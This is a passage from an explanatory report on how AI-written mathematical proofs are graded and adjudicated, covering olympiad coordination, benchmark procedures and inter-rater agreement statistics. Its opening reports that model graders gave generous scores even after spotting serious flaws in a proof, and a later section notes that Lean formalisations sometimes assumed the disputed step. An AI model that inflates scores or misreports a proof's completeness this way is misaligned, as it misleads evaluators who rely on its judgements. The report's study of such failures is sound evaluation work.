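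The team checked several other explanations for the generous scores. Llama and Qwen gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16 and 0.17), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Any bias towards models from the same family was at most 0.033. The leniency remained when the graders only had to choose between pass and fail. In runs that included a written critique, the graders often identified serious flaws and still gave generous scores. This suggests the leniency wasn't only carelessness from having to score before explaining, as the main runs required.

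### A rule for omissions

A rubric should name the reader the proof has to convince. For an olympiad, this might be a strong contestant who hasn't seen the problem. For a research problem, it might be a mathematician who works in the field but hasn't read the most closely related papers. The purpose of the proof matters too. Davies and colleagues report that the mathematicians in Weber and Czocher's study were less tolerant of gaps in a proof meant to establish a new result than in one written for recreation.

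After choosing a reader, a designer could adopt these rules:

1. The proof must convince the named reader without further help from the author. Graders ignore who wrote it and what the author probably knows.
2. The author may cite any theorem from a textbook or published paper, provided that they state it, show that its conditions hold and explain what follows. The source must contain the theorem, and the theorem must not be the problem in other words.
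3. The author must write out every step that the marking scheme lists as essential, or replace it with a citation that satisfies rule 2.
4. The author may omit any other step that is true and that the reader could fill in with at most five lines and no new idea. A grader who accepts such an omission writes down the missing lines.

The five-line limit is arbitrary, so the designer should test it on real proofs and adjust it. A university course would also need a narrower version of rule 2 that lists the theorems students may use.

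For the factoring argument in the divisor problem, the essential steps would be proving that one factor is a square, finding which factors can be squares, and checking which of the remaining values of n work. A solver can cite Mihăilescu's theorem for the second step without losing a point, but one who gives no reason for it loses a point because it is on the list of essential steps, even though its proof is short enough for rule 4.

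The same rules can settle the dispute about the smallest value of x + 1/x. If the scheme lists "show that some x gives 2" as an essential step, the solver who proves only the lower bound gets 6. If it doesn't, rule 4 applies and the solver gets 7, because the missing line is "x = 1 gives 2".

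## Settling disputed steps and scores

Even with clear rules for omissions, graders can disagree about whether a line satisfies them. In the divisor problem, a solver loses a point for not properly proving which of the factors can be squares. Suppose a solver writes "if 2ʳ + 1 = k², then 2ʳ = (k − 1)(k + 1), so r = 3" without further explanation. One grader gives the solution 7 because k − 1 and k + 1 must both be powers of 2, and any reader can see that only 2 and 4 differ by 2. Another gives it 6 because the solver didn't write down this reasoning.

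*Adjudication* is any procedure for settling a score on which graders differ. The IMO has a detailed one called *coordination*.

### How the IMO agrees on a score

Before the contest, the jury approves the marking schemes. It consists of the leaders of all the national teams and a chair. After the contest, the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) prescribe these steps:

1. The leader and deputy leader of each team assess their own students' solutions using the marking schemes. The coordinators assess the same solutions independently.
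2. For each problem, two coordinators meet two representatives of the country, normally the leader and deputy.
3. If the two sides agree on a whole number from 0 to 7, they both sign a form.
4. If they can't agree, they go to the problem captain, and then to the chief coordinator.
5. If the leader and the chief coordinator still disagree, the chief coordinator recommends a score to the jury, which decides.

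Chen explains that leaders make the best honest case they can for their students, while coordinators try to treat all students alike. Chen found the meetings much friendlier than a trial, though people joke that the leaders are defence lawyers and the coordinators prosecutors. The leader also translates, because students write in their own languages. The student is absent, so both sides have to argue from the script.

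In the dispute about r = 3, the leader would argue that the factorisation amounts to a proper proof. The coordinators would consider how they had treated the same line in other scripts. The two sides can't compromise on 6.5, so they have to decide whether the line is a proof.

Few disputes are escalated very far. In 2024, coordinators never had to consider taking a score to the jury. In 2025, Chen called over the problem captain just to confirm how strict the marking scheme was.

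Coordination makes scores more consistent because a single team handles every solution to a problem, although no one person reads them all. In 2025, Chen's table had about 100 of roughly 630 scripts, so the tables had to agree on how to treat unusual cases. The second reading also guards against errors caused by tiredness. In 2024, Chen read scripts from about 3 p.m. to 1 a.m., and the meetings began the next morning. Finally, coordinators have to explain their reasons aloud to someone who has studied the same script and wants a higher score.

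The procedure also puts pressure on coordinators to be generous. At the 2024 briefing, they heard that leaders who have a pleasant coordination will remember the IMO as a good one. A coordinator who wants to keep the meeting pleasant may give in to a persistent leader. There is a more obvious conflict of interest when the host country's coordinators score its own students. For those students, the regulations have the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem coordinate instead, with help from the problem captain.

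### Appeals that can't change the scheme

The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) follows the same steps up to the chief coordinator, but then sends the dispute to a committee of seven leaders. Under EGMO's *Guidelines for the Appeal Committee*, both sides explain their views, in writing or in person, and suggest a mark. The leader translates the relevant parts of the solution into English. A committee member who brings an appeal takes part in that case only as a leader.

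The committee must follow the approved marking scheme. It can change the scheme only in special situations and with the approval of both the chair of the jury and the chief coordinator. The IMO's regulations set no such limit and only require the jury to determine the appropriate score.

In the dispute about r = 3, an EGMO committee could decide that the line is a proper proof and give 7, or that it isn't and give 6. It couldn't decide that a one-point deduction for this omission is too harsh. That protects students who have already lost a point for the same omission and whose leaders accepted the deduction.

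When a scheme doesn't cover a case, such as a conditional proof in the divisor problem, a committee still has to decide how to apply it. Whoever decides should add the ruling to the scheme and apply it to every solution with the same feature. This is easier for AI evaluators than for an olympiad, because they can search all the proofs and nobody has signed off on the earlier scores.

### Nobody speaks for the model

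Graders of AI proofs usually all have the same job, and none of them has to look for everything that deserves credit. They can overlook good arguments as well as errors, particularly in proofs that are hard to read. One AI solution to First Proof's Möbius band problem described a construction made of six triangles without a single figure. A busy grader might have given up on the construction, which, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, surprised the reviewers and impressed them once they had disentangled it.

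It would be safer to give the leader's role to an independent grader than to the model's developer, who has a commercial interest in the score and might supply arguments that the proof doesn't contain. The grader would write the best case for a disputed proof, citing only lines in the proof and items in the scheme. Another independent grader would write the case against it, and the problem captain would decide. This takes extra time, so it makes most sense for proofs close to the pass mark.

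### Who graded the AI olympiad entries

The 2025 entries from Google DeepMind and OpenAI got the same score, but the companies arranged the grading differently. IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria as the students' solutions. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade each of its proofs independently, and finalised the scores once all three agreed.

The medallists who graded OpenAI's proofs were well qualified to judge whether a proof was complete. But they hadn't spent the previous days marking students' solutions to the same problems, so they had less to compare the proofs with. OpenAI also chose its own graders, which the IMO doesn't let countries do.

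In 2026, more companies used the official route. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports perfect scores for systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, which makes the RedNote app. Companies received the problems only after the students sat the exam, and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human help and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

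The same article reports that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other AI models and announced on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42. Readers can't tell whether such a score is equivalent to an official one unless they know who graded the proofs and how.

### Adjudication in AI test sets

Projects that grade AI proofs have used several procedures, all of them simpler than coordination.

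| Project | Who reads a proof first | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| ProofBench | Two experts for 41% of proofs, one for the rest | The two experts discuss any difference of more than a point and agree on a score |
| QEDBENCH | Two experts where possible | A third expert settles the score |
| First Proof, June 2026 | Two or three referees | An editorial board reads the reports and gives one verdict |
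| First Proof, October 2026 | Two or three referees | The solution counts as correct if the average correctness score is at least 0.5 |

ProofBench began with a *calibration session*, in which graders score the same sample, compare results and agree on rules before the main grading starts. Two experts graded 108 trial solutions, then shared what they had learned with the rest of the five-person team. It would be better for every new grader to score some of the sample before seeing the agreed scores, because graders who have only heard about a rule may apply it differently while thinking they understand it.

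When two ProofBench scores differed by more than a point, the experts first had to agree on a band and then on the exact score. Ma and colleagues used four bands: 0, 1 to 3 for partial progress, 4 to 6 for proofs that are almost finished, and 7. This order makes sense because whether a proof is nearly complete matters more than whether it deserves a 4 or a 5.

However, the one-point threshold doesn't match the bands. It triggers a discussion for scores of 1 and 3, which are in the same band, but not for 3 and 4 or 6 and 7, which are in different bands. The difference between 6 and 7 is the most important one for anyone counting complete proofs. A better rule would call for a discussion whenever the two scores are in different bands or more than a point apart.

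The ProofBench experts could also consult an AI-generated judgement before choosing a score. If the judgement misses an error, two experts who both read it are more likely to miss the error too, which makes their agreement weaker evidence about the proof. Graders should record their own scores before reading such a judgement.

Graders can also report doubts before anyone disagrees with them. *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide from the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, lets graders of AI proofs mark a grade as uncertain if they explain why. They can do this for a borderline mistake, but not because they haven't read the whole proof. A grader who lacks the necessary knowledge can mark a proof as out of depth, which sends it to someone else. Graders can also leave a very long and tedious proof ungraded, and the tool won't reassign it. Skipping these proofs saves time but could distort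 a comparison between models, because they will come mostly from models that write long calculations.

### Votes and conversations

A third opinion is most useful if the third grader knows why the first two disagreed. Suppose a proof has a fatal error and each grader, reading independently, has a 30% chance of missing it. The first two both miss it 9% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. If a third grader then casts the deciding vote without hearing the objection, the proof passes in another 12.6% of cases (0.42 × 0.3), for a total of 21.6%. If the grader who found the error instead shows it to the other, and the other recognises it, the proof passes only when both missed the error, 9% of the time.

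Averaging scores, like voting, can hide a serious error that only one referee found. *From Solvers to Research* notes that First Proof's October threshold allows for minor errors that are easy to correct. But a solution would also pass, with an average of 0.5, if one referee gave it 1 and the other found a serious error and gave it 0.

Discussion works less well when the graders have noticed the same things and differ only in strictness. The more senior or stubborn grader may win, whatever the merits. A third person can reduce this risk by scoring the proof alone first, then reading both graders' reasons and checking any claimed error.

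In First Proof's June procedure, referees met in person and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, but had to make their own judgements. The editorial board then worked from their written reports, which sometimes showed that referees disagreed only about labels. One referee of a solution to the computability problem wanted minor revisions because some of the wording was hard to understand. The other called the solution essentially flawless, but noted that its description of its own strategy was misleading or even false. Both thought the proof was correct, though the second referee had arguably found the more serious fault. The board chose minor revisions.

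First Proof was less strict than the IMO about conflicts of interest. One referee of the Möbius band solutions complained that a solution cited other papers but not the referee's own. The problem-setter had written the missing paper, so the setter was evidently judging solutions that had copied the setter's work. The solution still passed because a correct proof could not fail for bad citations alone.

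Some projects save expert time by using a model as the second reader. In *ProofLoom* (2026), a project that translates research on optimisation into Lean, a human expert and a model independently rate each translation on a seven-point scale. If they agree, the human's rating stands.

Sending a dispute to more models also costs little, but they may agree because they share blind spots. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of three model judges to decide, for example, whether an AI review had found an error planted in a scientific paper. The judges were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 first-round decisions. For planted errors that went to a second round, which used the paper's PDF, 92.3% of decisions matched the first-round majority. The first majority may usually have been right, or the second round may have repeated its mistakes. Comparing a sample of the decisions with human decisions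 would help tell which.

### When a step stays disputed

A decisive check can sometimes settle a dispute. In one solution to First Proof's metric geometry problem, a referee noticed that enlarging both rectangles by a factor of c multiplies the left sides of two inequalities by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so the inequalities can't hold at every size. When nobody can find such a check, evaluators have four main options, each of which changes what the score measures.

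**A grader can ask the system to expand a disputed step.** If asked why r must be 3, a strong model would reply that k − 1 and k + 1 are powers of 2 that differ by 2. As with any skipped step, the answer shouldn't change the original proof's score. The question also shows the system where the gap is, so asking about several steps, including undisputed ones, would be a fairer test.

Follow-up questions also make it harder to tell how much of the work an AI did alone. According to Harvard FAS, it was sometimes unclear in First Proof's first batch how much mathematicians had guided the AI. Later batches avoid this problem by banning human help.

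If evaluators accept an expanded or corrected proof, they should score it as a new version, because a score for a repaired proof doesn't show how reliable the system's first attempts are. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 14 proofs in OpenAI's October release of AI-written mathematics needed repairs within four days. They call such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics.

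**Formalising the step** in Lean can settle whether a claim, such as the one the matroid solution left unproved, is true. The original solution still wouldn't be a proof, because someone else would have supplied the missing argument. Formalising would help even less in the dispute about r = 3, since both graders already know the claim is true.

The person or model writing the Lean code can also avoid the disputed step by assuming it, or prove something slightly different, as happened with some of the code in OpenAI's October release. *ProofLoom*'s rubric limits a translation to 5 out of 7 if it assumes a central step of the proof, and to 3 if it proves the wrong conclusion.

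Evaluators can ask a specialist about a disputed step, but this changes the reader whom the proof has to convince. A specialist may fill a gap without noticing it, so evaluators should ask the specialist to write out the missing argument, then decide whether the rubric's named reader could have found it. In the Möbius band solution, for example, other readers could check the unclear step once somebody had written down the textbook formula behind it.

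Specialists may also be unable to give a firm answer quickly. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its system solved an open problem submitted by one of the paper's authors. To keep the assessment independent, the team sent the solution to three outside experts, who judged the results new and the argument "likely correct". The author and the experts have since verified most of the proof together while preparing a follow-up paper. This second check gives more confidence in the theorem, but it was not independent of the team. A rubric could record such a proof as provisionally correct and give the date.

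There may also be too few specialists. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a model whose training began on 28 August 2026 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. An independent group now advises OpenAI on how to review and announce such results.

**Publishing both scores** leaves the proof and its intended reader unchanged, and is the most honest option when graders understand each other's reasons and still disagree. The solution to the divisor problem would appear as "6 or 7", with a sentence about the missing line. If a system has six clear passes and one disputed proof, its total is 6 to 7 out of 10. Two systems whose ranges overlap may not have a clear winner, which makes them harder to rank but reports the results accurately.

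A contest that needs a single score can set a default in advance for disputes that graders can't resolve. If the score will support a claim that a system proved a theorem, the lower score is the better default, because the author has to convince the reader. The same default has to apply to every system, and graders should not know which system wrote the proof when they decide whether a dispute can be resolved.

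### Keeping the first scores

Consensus can hide how uncertain a score was. Suppose two experts independently give one proof a 5, but give another proof a 2 and a 6 before agreeing on a 5. In a dataset that contains only final scores, the two 5s look equally certain. If a model grader later gives the second proof a 3, it is counted as two points off, even though it was only one point from one expert's first score and the experts themselves started four points apart.

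The final scores in ProofBench are consensus scores, which are probably more accurate than the graders' initial independent scores because discussion can correct oversights. But agreement after discussion is 100% by design, so only the independent scores can show how far the experts agreed and whether one grader is consistently severe. Similarly, OpenAI's announcement of unanimous scores in 2025 didn't show whether the three medallists had agreed from the start.

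Evaluators should save each grader's first score and reasons before any discussion, and add the final score without overwriting them. They should also record why a score changed, because a second reader can catch errors that a grader overlooked, but a rubric item that graders interpreted differently needs to be reworded.

Published records also let other people apply their own rules. First Proof released its referee reports along with the board's verdicts and reasoning, so *ProofCouncil* could compare its system with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro after excluding the problem on which its system had produced nothing because of technical errors. On the other nine problems, ProofCouncil solved six and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four. The official score on all ten was six to five.

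## Measuring how far graders agree

A team that keeps every grader's first score can calculate how closely the graders agreed before any discussion. Several statistics measure this, and they can give very different impressions of the same scores.

### Exact and near agreement

*Exact agreement* is the share of proofs that get the same score from two graders. *Agreement within one point* also counts pairs of scores that differ by one. Ospanov and colleagues report both measures for two sets of olympiad proofs with planted errors. In each set, two experts independently scored every proof from 0 to 7.

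| | 48 proofs, errors planted by people | 50 proofs, errors planted by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 58% | 51% |
| Within one point | 85% | 100% |
| Within two points | 94% | 100% |
| Average difference | 0.62 points | 0.49 points |

The experts gave identical scores less often on the second set, but their scores there never differed by more than one point. On the first set, about one pair of scores in seven differed by at least two points. The second set is better for averaging scores over many proofs. Agreement within one point and the average difference are not much help for counting complete proofs, because both measures treat a 6 and a 7 as nearly the same.

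These percentages are also imprecise. With 48 proofs, an observed agreement of 58% is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 72%, and the proofs in the first set answer only six different problems.

Agreement within one point can be high simply because many solutions receive similar scores. Mahdavi and colleagues collected 385 AI solutions to problems from two 2025 olympiads and left out many that scored 0 because there were so many of them. Even then, a grader who gave every solution the most common score would have come within a point of the human score 56% of the time.

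Proofs that are easy to grade also raise agreement. Ma and colleagues found that one model grader came within a point of the experts on 76.5% of the proofs in ProofBench, but on 95.8% of proofs by two weaker models. At least 70% of the weaker models' proofs were worth 0, and such proofs are easy to recognise. An agreement figure therefore means little without the distribution of scores.

### Agreement beyond chance

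*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each gave out the same number of passes and fails, but at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two graders pass or fail 100 proofs and differ on 8 of them. Both fail 90 proofs and both pass 2, and each grader passes 4 proofs that the other fails. Each has then passed 6 proofs and failed 94, so chance agreement is

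0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887,

and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If instead both graders fail 46 proofs and both pass 46, they still agree on 92%. Chance agreement is now only 0.5, and kappa is 0.84.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one outcome is rare, which statisticians call the *prevalence problem*. The low value is still a useful warning, although some treat it as a defect of kappa. In the first set, at least one grader passed 10 proofs, but both graders passed only 2 of them. Each grader passed six, so a team relying on either one would report that the system had solved six problems, but the two lists would have only two problems in common.

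The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction that is less affected by rare outcomes. For pass/fail scores, it uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of proofs that the two graders pass. With q = 0.06, chance agreement is only 0.11 and the coefficient is 0.91. Gwet called this version AC1. AC2 extends it to scales with more levels and gives partial credit for near misses.

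Gwet's coefficient can overstate agreement. The last column of the table shows an example in which one grader fails all 100 proofs without reading them, and the other reads them and passes 6. "Agreement on passes" is the chance that a proof passed by one grader was also passed by the other, averaged over all the passes they gave.

| | Few good proofs | Half good proofs | Few good proofs, one grader fails everything |
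|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 90 | 46 | 94 |
| Both pass | 2 | 46 | 0 |
| They differ | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Exact agreement | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on passes | 33% | 92% | 0% |

The grader who read nothing gets the highest AC1 of the three. This failure is clear from both kappa and agreement on passes, and agreement on passes is easier to explain. For pass/fail scores, it is best to publish the four counts, since readers can calculate any of these statistics from them.

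In a real example from law, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had two annotators rate a model's summaries of legal questions from 1 to 5, and nearly every rating was close to the top. AC2 was at least 0.93 for every quality they rated, including one on which they agreed exactly only 64% of the time. Kappa was unstable on these ratings because so few differed from the most common one.

Anyone who reports AC2 should also say how they calculated it. The formula Mahdavi and colleagues call AC2 is a weighted form of Scott's pi, an older statistic that corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does. This formula gives 0.29 instead of 0.91 for the set with few good proofs.

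### Statistics for a 0–7 scale

Plain kappa treats a 6 and a 7 as just as different as a 0 and a 7. *Quadratically weighted kappa* (QWK) takes the size of each difference into account:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two graders' scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

Squaring means one difference of three points counts as much as nine differences of one point. Textbooks usually write the formula with weights (i − j)²/(K − 1)² for scores i and j on a scale with K levels, but the denominator cancels.

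Because QWK compares the graders' differences with the spread of the scores, it can be high despite serious disagreement when scores bunch at the two ends of the scale. Suppose two graders score 100 proofs, and both give 0 to 45 of them and 7 to another 45. On each of the remaining ten, one grader gives 2 and the other gives 5, with each grader giving the higher score five times. The average squared difference is 0.9, and the difference expected by chance is 22.5, so QWK is 0.96. This indicates almost perfect agreement, even though the graders were three points apart on every proof that received partial credit.

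Proof scores bunch like this partly because many olympiad schemes leave a gap between the scores for unfinished and complete solutions. Model strength also matters, since weak models get mostly zeros and a model that scores 98% on an olympiad gets almost all sevens. When one score dominates, kappa depends on a handful of proofs. A designer who cares about partial credit should calculate agreement separately for proofs that at least one grader scored from 1 to 6.

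In the two sets that Ospanov and colleagues graded, the average squared difference was about 1.2 on the first and 0.5 on the second, yet QWK rose only from 0.76 to 0.78. This is probably because the scores in the second set were less spread out.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proofs. In one common version, it is

variance between proofs / (variance between proofs + variance between graders' severities + remaining variance).

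If these variances are 6, 0.5 and 1, the correlation is 6/7.5 = 0.80. Leaving severity out of the denominator raises it to 0.86, and some researchers do this because they only need the graders to rank proofs in the same order. With severity included, the correlation for the same graders would be just 0.50 on a narrower set of proofs with a variance of 1.5. With two graders and many proofs, the version that includes severity is almost the same as QWK and has the same weakness. However, it also works with three or more graders.

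### How well experts agree on AI proofs

The largest set of double-graded AI proofs comes from Dekoninck and colleagues. Thirteen judges marked 5,062 proofs correct or incorrect. About one proof in ten had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. About 43% of all the proofs were correct. If the double-graded proofs had the same mix, kappa was about 0.80, so the high agreement isn't due to one verdict being much rarer than the other.

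The team also estimated how often a single judge is wrong. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong. If each is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, then

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p = 5%. This assumes that judges reject a good proof as often as they accept a bad one. But most disagreements came from overlooked errors. If judges only ever go wrong by overlooking errors, and 57% of the proofs are flawed, the same agreement rate means that each judge passes about 9% of the flawed proofs. The true figure could be higher, since two judges who miss the same well-hidden error count as agreeing. Judges could also decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted, which removed some of the hardest cases.

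Ma and colleagues double-graded about 178 of the proofs in ProofBench, or 41%, on a 0–7 scale. The two scores were within one point of each other for 87.5% of these proofs and at least two points apart for the other 22 or so. The 178 proofs weren't a random sample, because the double-grading covered every problem from 2025 and every problem from EGMO and APMO, but none from the Putnam.

The calibration session, the shared AI-generated judgements and working in the same meeting rooms could each have raised agreement. Ma and colleagues give no exact agreement or kappa for these scores, so readers cannot tell how much of the 87.5% came from proofs that were plainly worth 0.

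### Teaching assistants grading proofs

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied people who grade proofs as part of their job. They randomly chose 30 students' answers to the hardest proof question on an assignment in an undergraduate computer science course. The question had five parts, each building on earlier ones. One of three graduate teaching assistants and one of three undergraduate assistants independently graded each answer. For each part, both graders picked one item from a list for the quality of the solution and another for the quality of the writing.

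| Part | Same item for the solution | Same item for the writing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 93% |
| C | 73% | 93% |
| D | 70% | 97% |
| E | 93% | 93% |
| All parts | 87% | 95% |

When the assistants disagreed, it was usually because one of them had missed an error, as with Dekoninck and colleagues' judges. The study also compared the assistants with a model grader, which more often found the same errors but judged them more harshly.

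The agreement on writing is surprising, since opinions about writing usually vary more than opinions about correctness. The graders may have agreed only because most students got the same item, but Mahinpei and colleagues report no kappa, so readers can't check this. With only 30 answers, the 95% interval for part C runs from 53% to 87%, which is too wide to determine whether parts C and D were really harder to grade than part E.

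### What school examinations show

Examination boards have far more data. In England, boards monitor markers by giving each of them some answers that senior examiners have already marked, typically about one in twenty, without saying which ones they are. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million such marks and re-marks from summer 2017 for Ofqual, England's exam regulator.

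A candidate's "definitive" grade is the one that the senior examiners' marks would produce. The calculated probability of getting it was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. For every qualification, candidates had at least a 95% chance of getting that grade or one next to it.

Proofs are not necessarily easy to mark just because they are mathematics. School mathematics papers consist mostly of short questions with an objectively correct answer, and they have enough questions that marks wrongly given and marks wrongly withheld tend to cancel out. An olympiad has only six long answers. The grade figures also depend on how far apart the grade boundaries are.

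Questions worth six marks are a better comparison because their scale nearly matches the olympiad's. Rhead and colleagues cite international studies in which markers of such questions gave the same mark 46% to 75% of the time and were within one mark of each other 87% to 98% of the time. English markers did about as well in seven subjects, including history, geography and physics. The experts had similar figures, 58% and 85%, for the olympiad proofs with errors planted by people. Proof grading on a 0–7 scale therefore looks roughly as consistent as the marking of six-mark history questions, and a designer shouldn't expect it to be as precise as the marking of a school mathematics paper.

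### Whether rubrics improve agreement

Jonsson and Svingby (2007), in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics*, reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they have separate criteria, apply to one task, and come with sample answers or training. Marking schemes for single problems meet the first two conditions. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, found that rubrics can lead graders to "a relatively common interpretation" of students' work, but asked for more rigorous studies.

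Better agreement can have a drawback. Ellison's *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking* mentions the criticism that rubrics encourage students to aim at the stated criteria. Chen makes a similar complaint about exploitable marking schemes.

A rubric alone doesn't guarantee that graders agree. In Sollerman's *How Raters Differ*, six experienced teachers scored 74 students in oral mathematics tests from Sweden's national examinations. The teachers had the same rubrics and written instructions but no joint practice session. They gave the same total score only 17% to 27% of the time, depending on the type of test, yet said they were fairly or very certain of 85% to 92% of their judgements. Oral tests are harder to score than written proofs because a teacher can't reread what a student said, but the result is still a good reason not to accept graders' confidence as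 evidence that they agree.

### Severity

In one of Sollerman's tests, small groups of students discussed a problem with a teacher. Kappa was only 0.16, yet the teachers largely agreed on which students had done better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Much of the disagreement came from differences in severity, since in 11 of the 15 possible pairs of teachers, one scored consistently higher than the other. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of difference. If one grader always gives two points less than another, their scores still have a perfect correlation of 1.

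Severity is easier to correct than carelessness, provided the graders have some proofs in common. Suppose Ana grades one model's proofs and gives them an average of 3.0, while Ben grades another model's proofs and gives them 3.6. Ben's model may be better, or Ana may be stricter, and no statistic can separate these explanations unless the two graders share some proofs. If both also grade the same 40 proofs, and Ana's scores on them are 0.8 lower on average, then adding 0.8 to her model's average raises it to 3.8, ahead of Ben's.

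Adding a constant isn't quite right, however, because a strict grader can't score a worthless proof any lower than 0. The *many-facet Rasch model* handles this by working with probabilities. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for people taking a test. Applied to AI models solving problems, it is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ.

Here Pₖ is the probability that a proof gets the score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gets one point less. The model's ability is θ, the problem's difficulty is δ, and the grader's severity is λ. The last term, τₖ, is the extra difficulty of getting from k − 1 to k. Software estimates all of these at once from the scores.

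Suppose that for a grader of average severity, with λ = 0, the right-hand side is 0 for k = 7. This grader is as likely to give the proof a 7 as a 6. For a stricter grader with λ = 1, the ratio of the probability of a 7 to that of a 6 falls to e⁻¹, or about 0.37. When this grader gives the proof either a 6 or a 7, the score is a 7 about 27% of the time.

A Rasch analysis can show whether low agreement comes from some graders being stricter than others or from inconsistent scoring. In *VetScore* (2026), veterinary students and practitioners rated how harmful the claims in AI-written answers could be. They often disagreed, but the analysis indicated that each rater used the scale fairly consistently, though differently from the others. A team whose graders differ in this way can adjust the scores or agree on what each level means. If individual graders are inconsistent, the team needs more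 readings of each proof.

High agreement can also hide a scale that works badly. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models rated social media comments for hate speech. They agreed well on an item about violence, but its steps τₖ were out of order, meaning that some higher levels were easier to reach than lower ones. This happens when raters rarely use some of the levels. Disordered steps don't necessarily show that a scale for grading proofs is faulty, because a scheme that deliberately avoids 3s and 4s will produce them even when it works as intended.

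The standard model treats a grader's strictness as constant over time and across kinds of work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that strictness may vary with the work and the order in which a grader sees it. A grader of proofs might be strict about missing diagrams and lenient about algebra, or become less patient after 50 long calculations. Giving each grader the proofs in a different random order keeps such drift from favouring one AI model. Test organisers can also include a few proofs with agreed scores throughout the grading, as examination boards do.

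### More graders or more problems

A team with money for more grading can hire more graders or add problems. *Generalizability theory* helps the team choose because it separates the error in a score by cause. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts this approach with classical test theory, which lumps all error together.

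Suppose that several AI models attempt the same P problems, and the same R graders score every proof. The error variance of a model's average score, when the aim is to compare models, is

s(mp)/P + s(mr)/R + s(mpr)/(PR).

The first variance, s(mp), is large if different models do well on different problems, so that the choice of problems favours some models. The second, s(mr), is large if graders differ in which models' proofs they prefer, for example because one grader dislikes a model's terse style. Everything else goes into s(mpr), including a grader's mistake on a single proof.

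With invented variances of 4, 0.2 and 1, the square root of the total, or standard error, comes out as follows.

| Problems | Graders | Readings per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 2 | 24 | 0.69 |

Doubling the number of graders requires as much reading as doubling the number of problems, but reduces the error far less. Most of the error comes from having only six problems, so more careful grading cannot remove it.

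*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) gives the smallest difference between two systems that a test can detect as about 1.96 × √2 times the standard error. With six problems and two graders, that is 2.6 points out of 7. An olympiad can therefore separate a very good model from a poor one, but it can't rank models whose averages differ by half a point.

Adding graders matters more when the differences are small. With the same invented variances, a team that wants to detect a one-point difference needs 150 problems with two graders (300 readings per model) or 54 problems with four (216 readings per model). With one grader, no number of problems is enough, because adding problems doesn't reduce s(mr), which stays at 0.2. If the only grader dislikes a model's style, that grader can mark it down on the added problems too.

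Anand measured this effect with model judges scoring chatbots' answers, which are quite different from proofs, using a reliability coefficient that equals 1 when scores contain no error. Researchers often want at least 0.8. On one popular test, the coefficient for a single judge from a panel of nine could not exceed 0.60 with any number of questions. With only the six current-generation judges, the limit rose to 0.798. A test's reliability thus depends on which judges its designers consider acceptable. People who grade proofs will have their own limit, which would need to be measured.

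The formula leaves out severity because a strict grader who reads every model's proofs lowers all the models' scores equally. Severity does matter if different graders read different models' proofs, or if a team compares a score with a fixed standard, such as an average of 5 points, instead of with other models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, uses the term "relative error" for error that changes the order of the scores. Absolute error also includes anything that shifts all the scores up or down. For a fixed standard, the difficulty of the chosen problems matters too, since an easy set would help every model reach it.

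The variances for a real test can come from a pilot in which at least two graders score every model's proofs of perhaps a dozen problems. Having each model attempt each problem more than once also helps, because with a single attempt, s(mp) mixes the model's lasting strengths and weaknesses with luck. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck without requiring new problems.

### Comparing proofs instead of scoring them

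The main alternative to a rubric is *comparative judgement*. A judge reads two proofs and decides which is better, without giving either a score. After many such decisions by several judges, a statistical model gives each proof a value. If proofs A and B have the values a and b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Two proofs with equal values each win half the time. A proof whose value is 1 higher than the other's wins 73% of the time, and one whose value is 2 higher wins 88% of the time. A computer calculates the values that best fit the judges' decisions.

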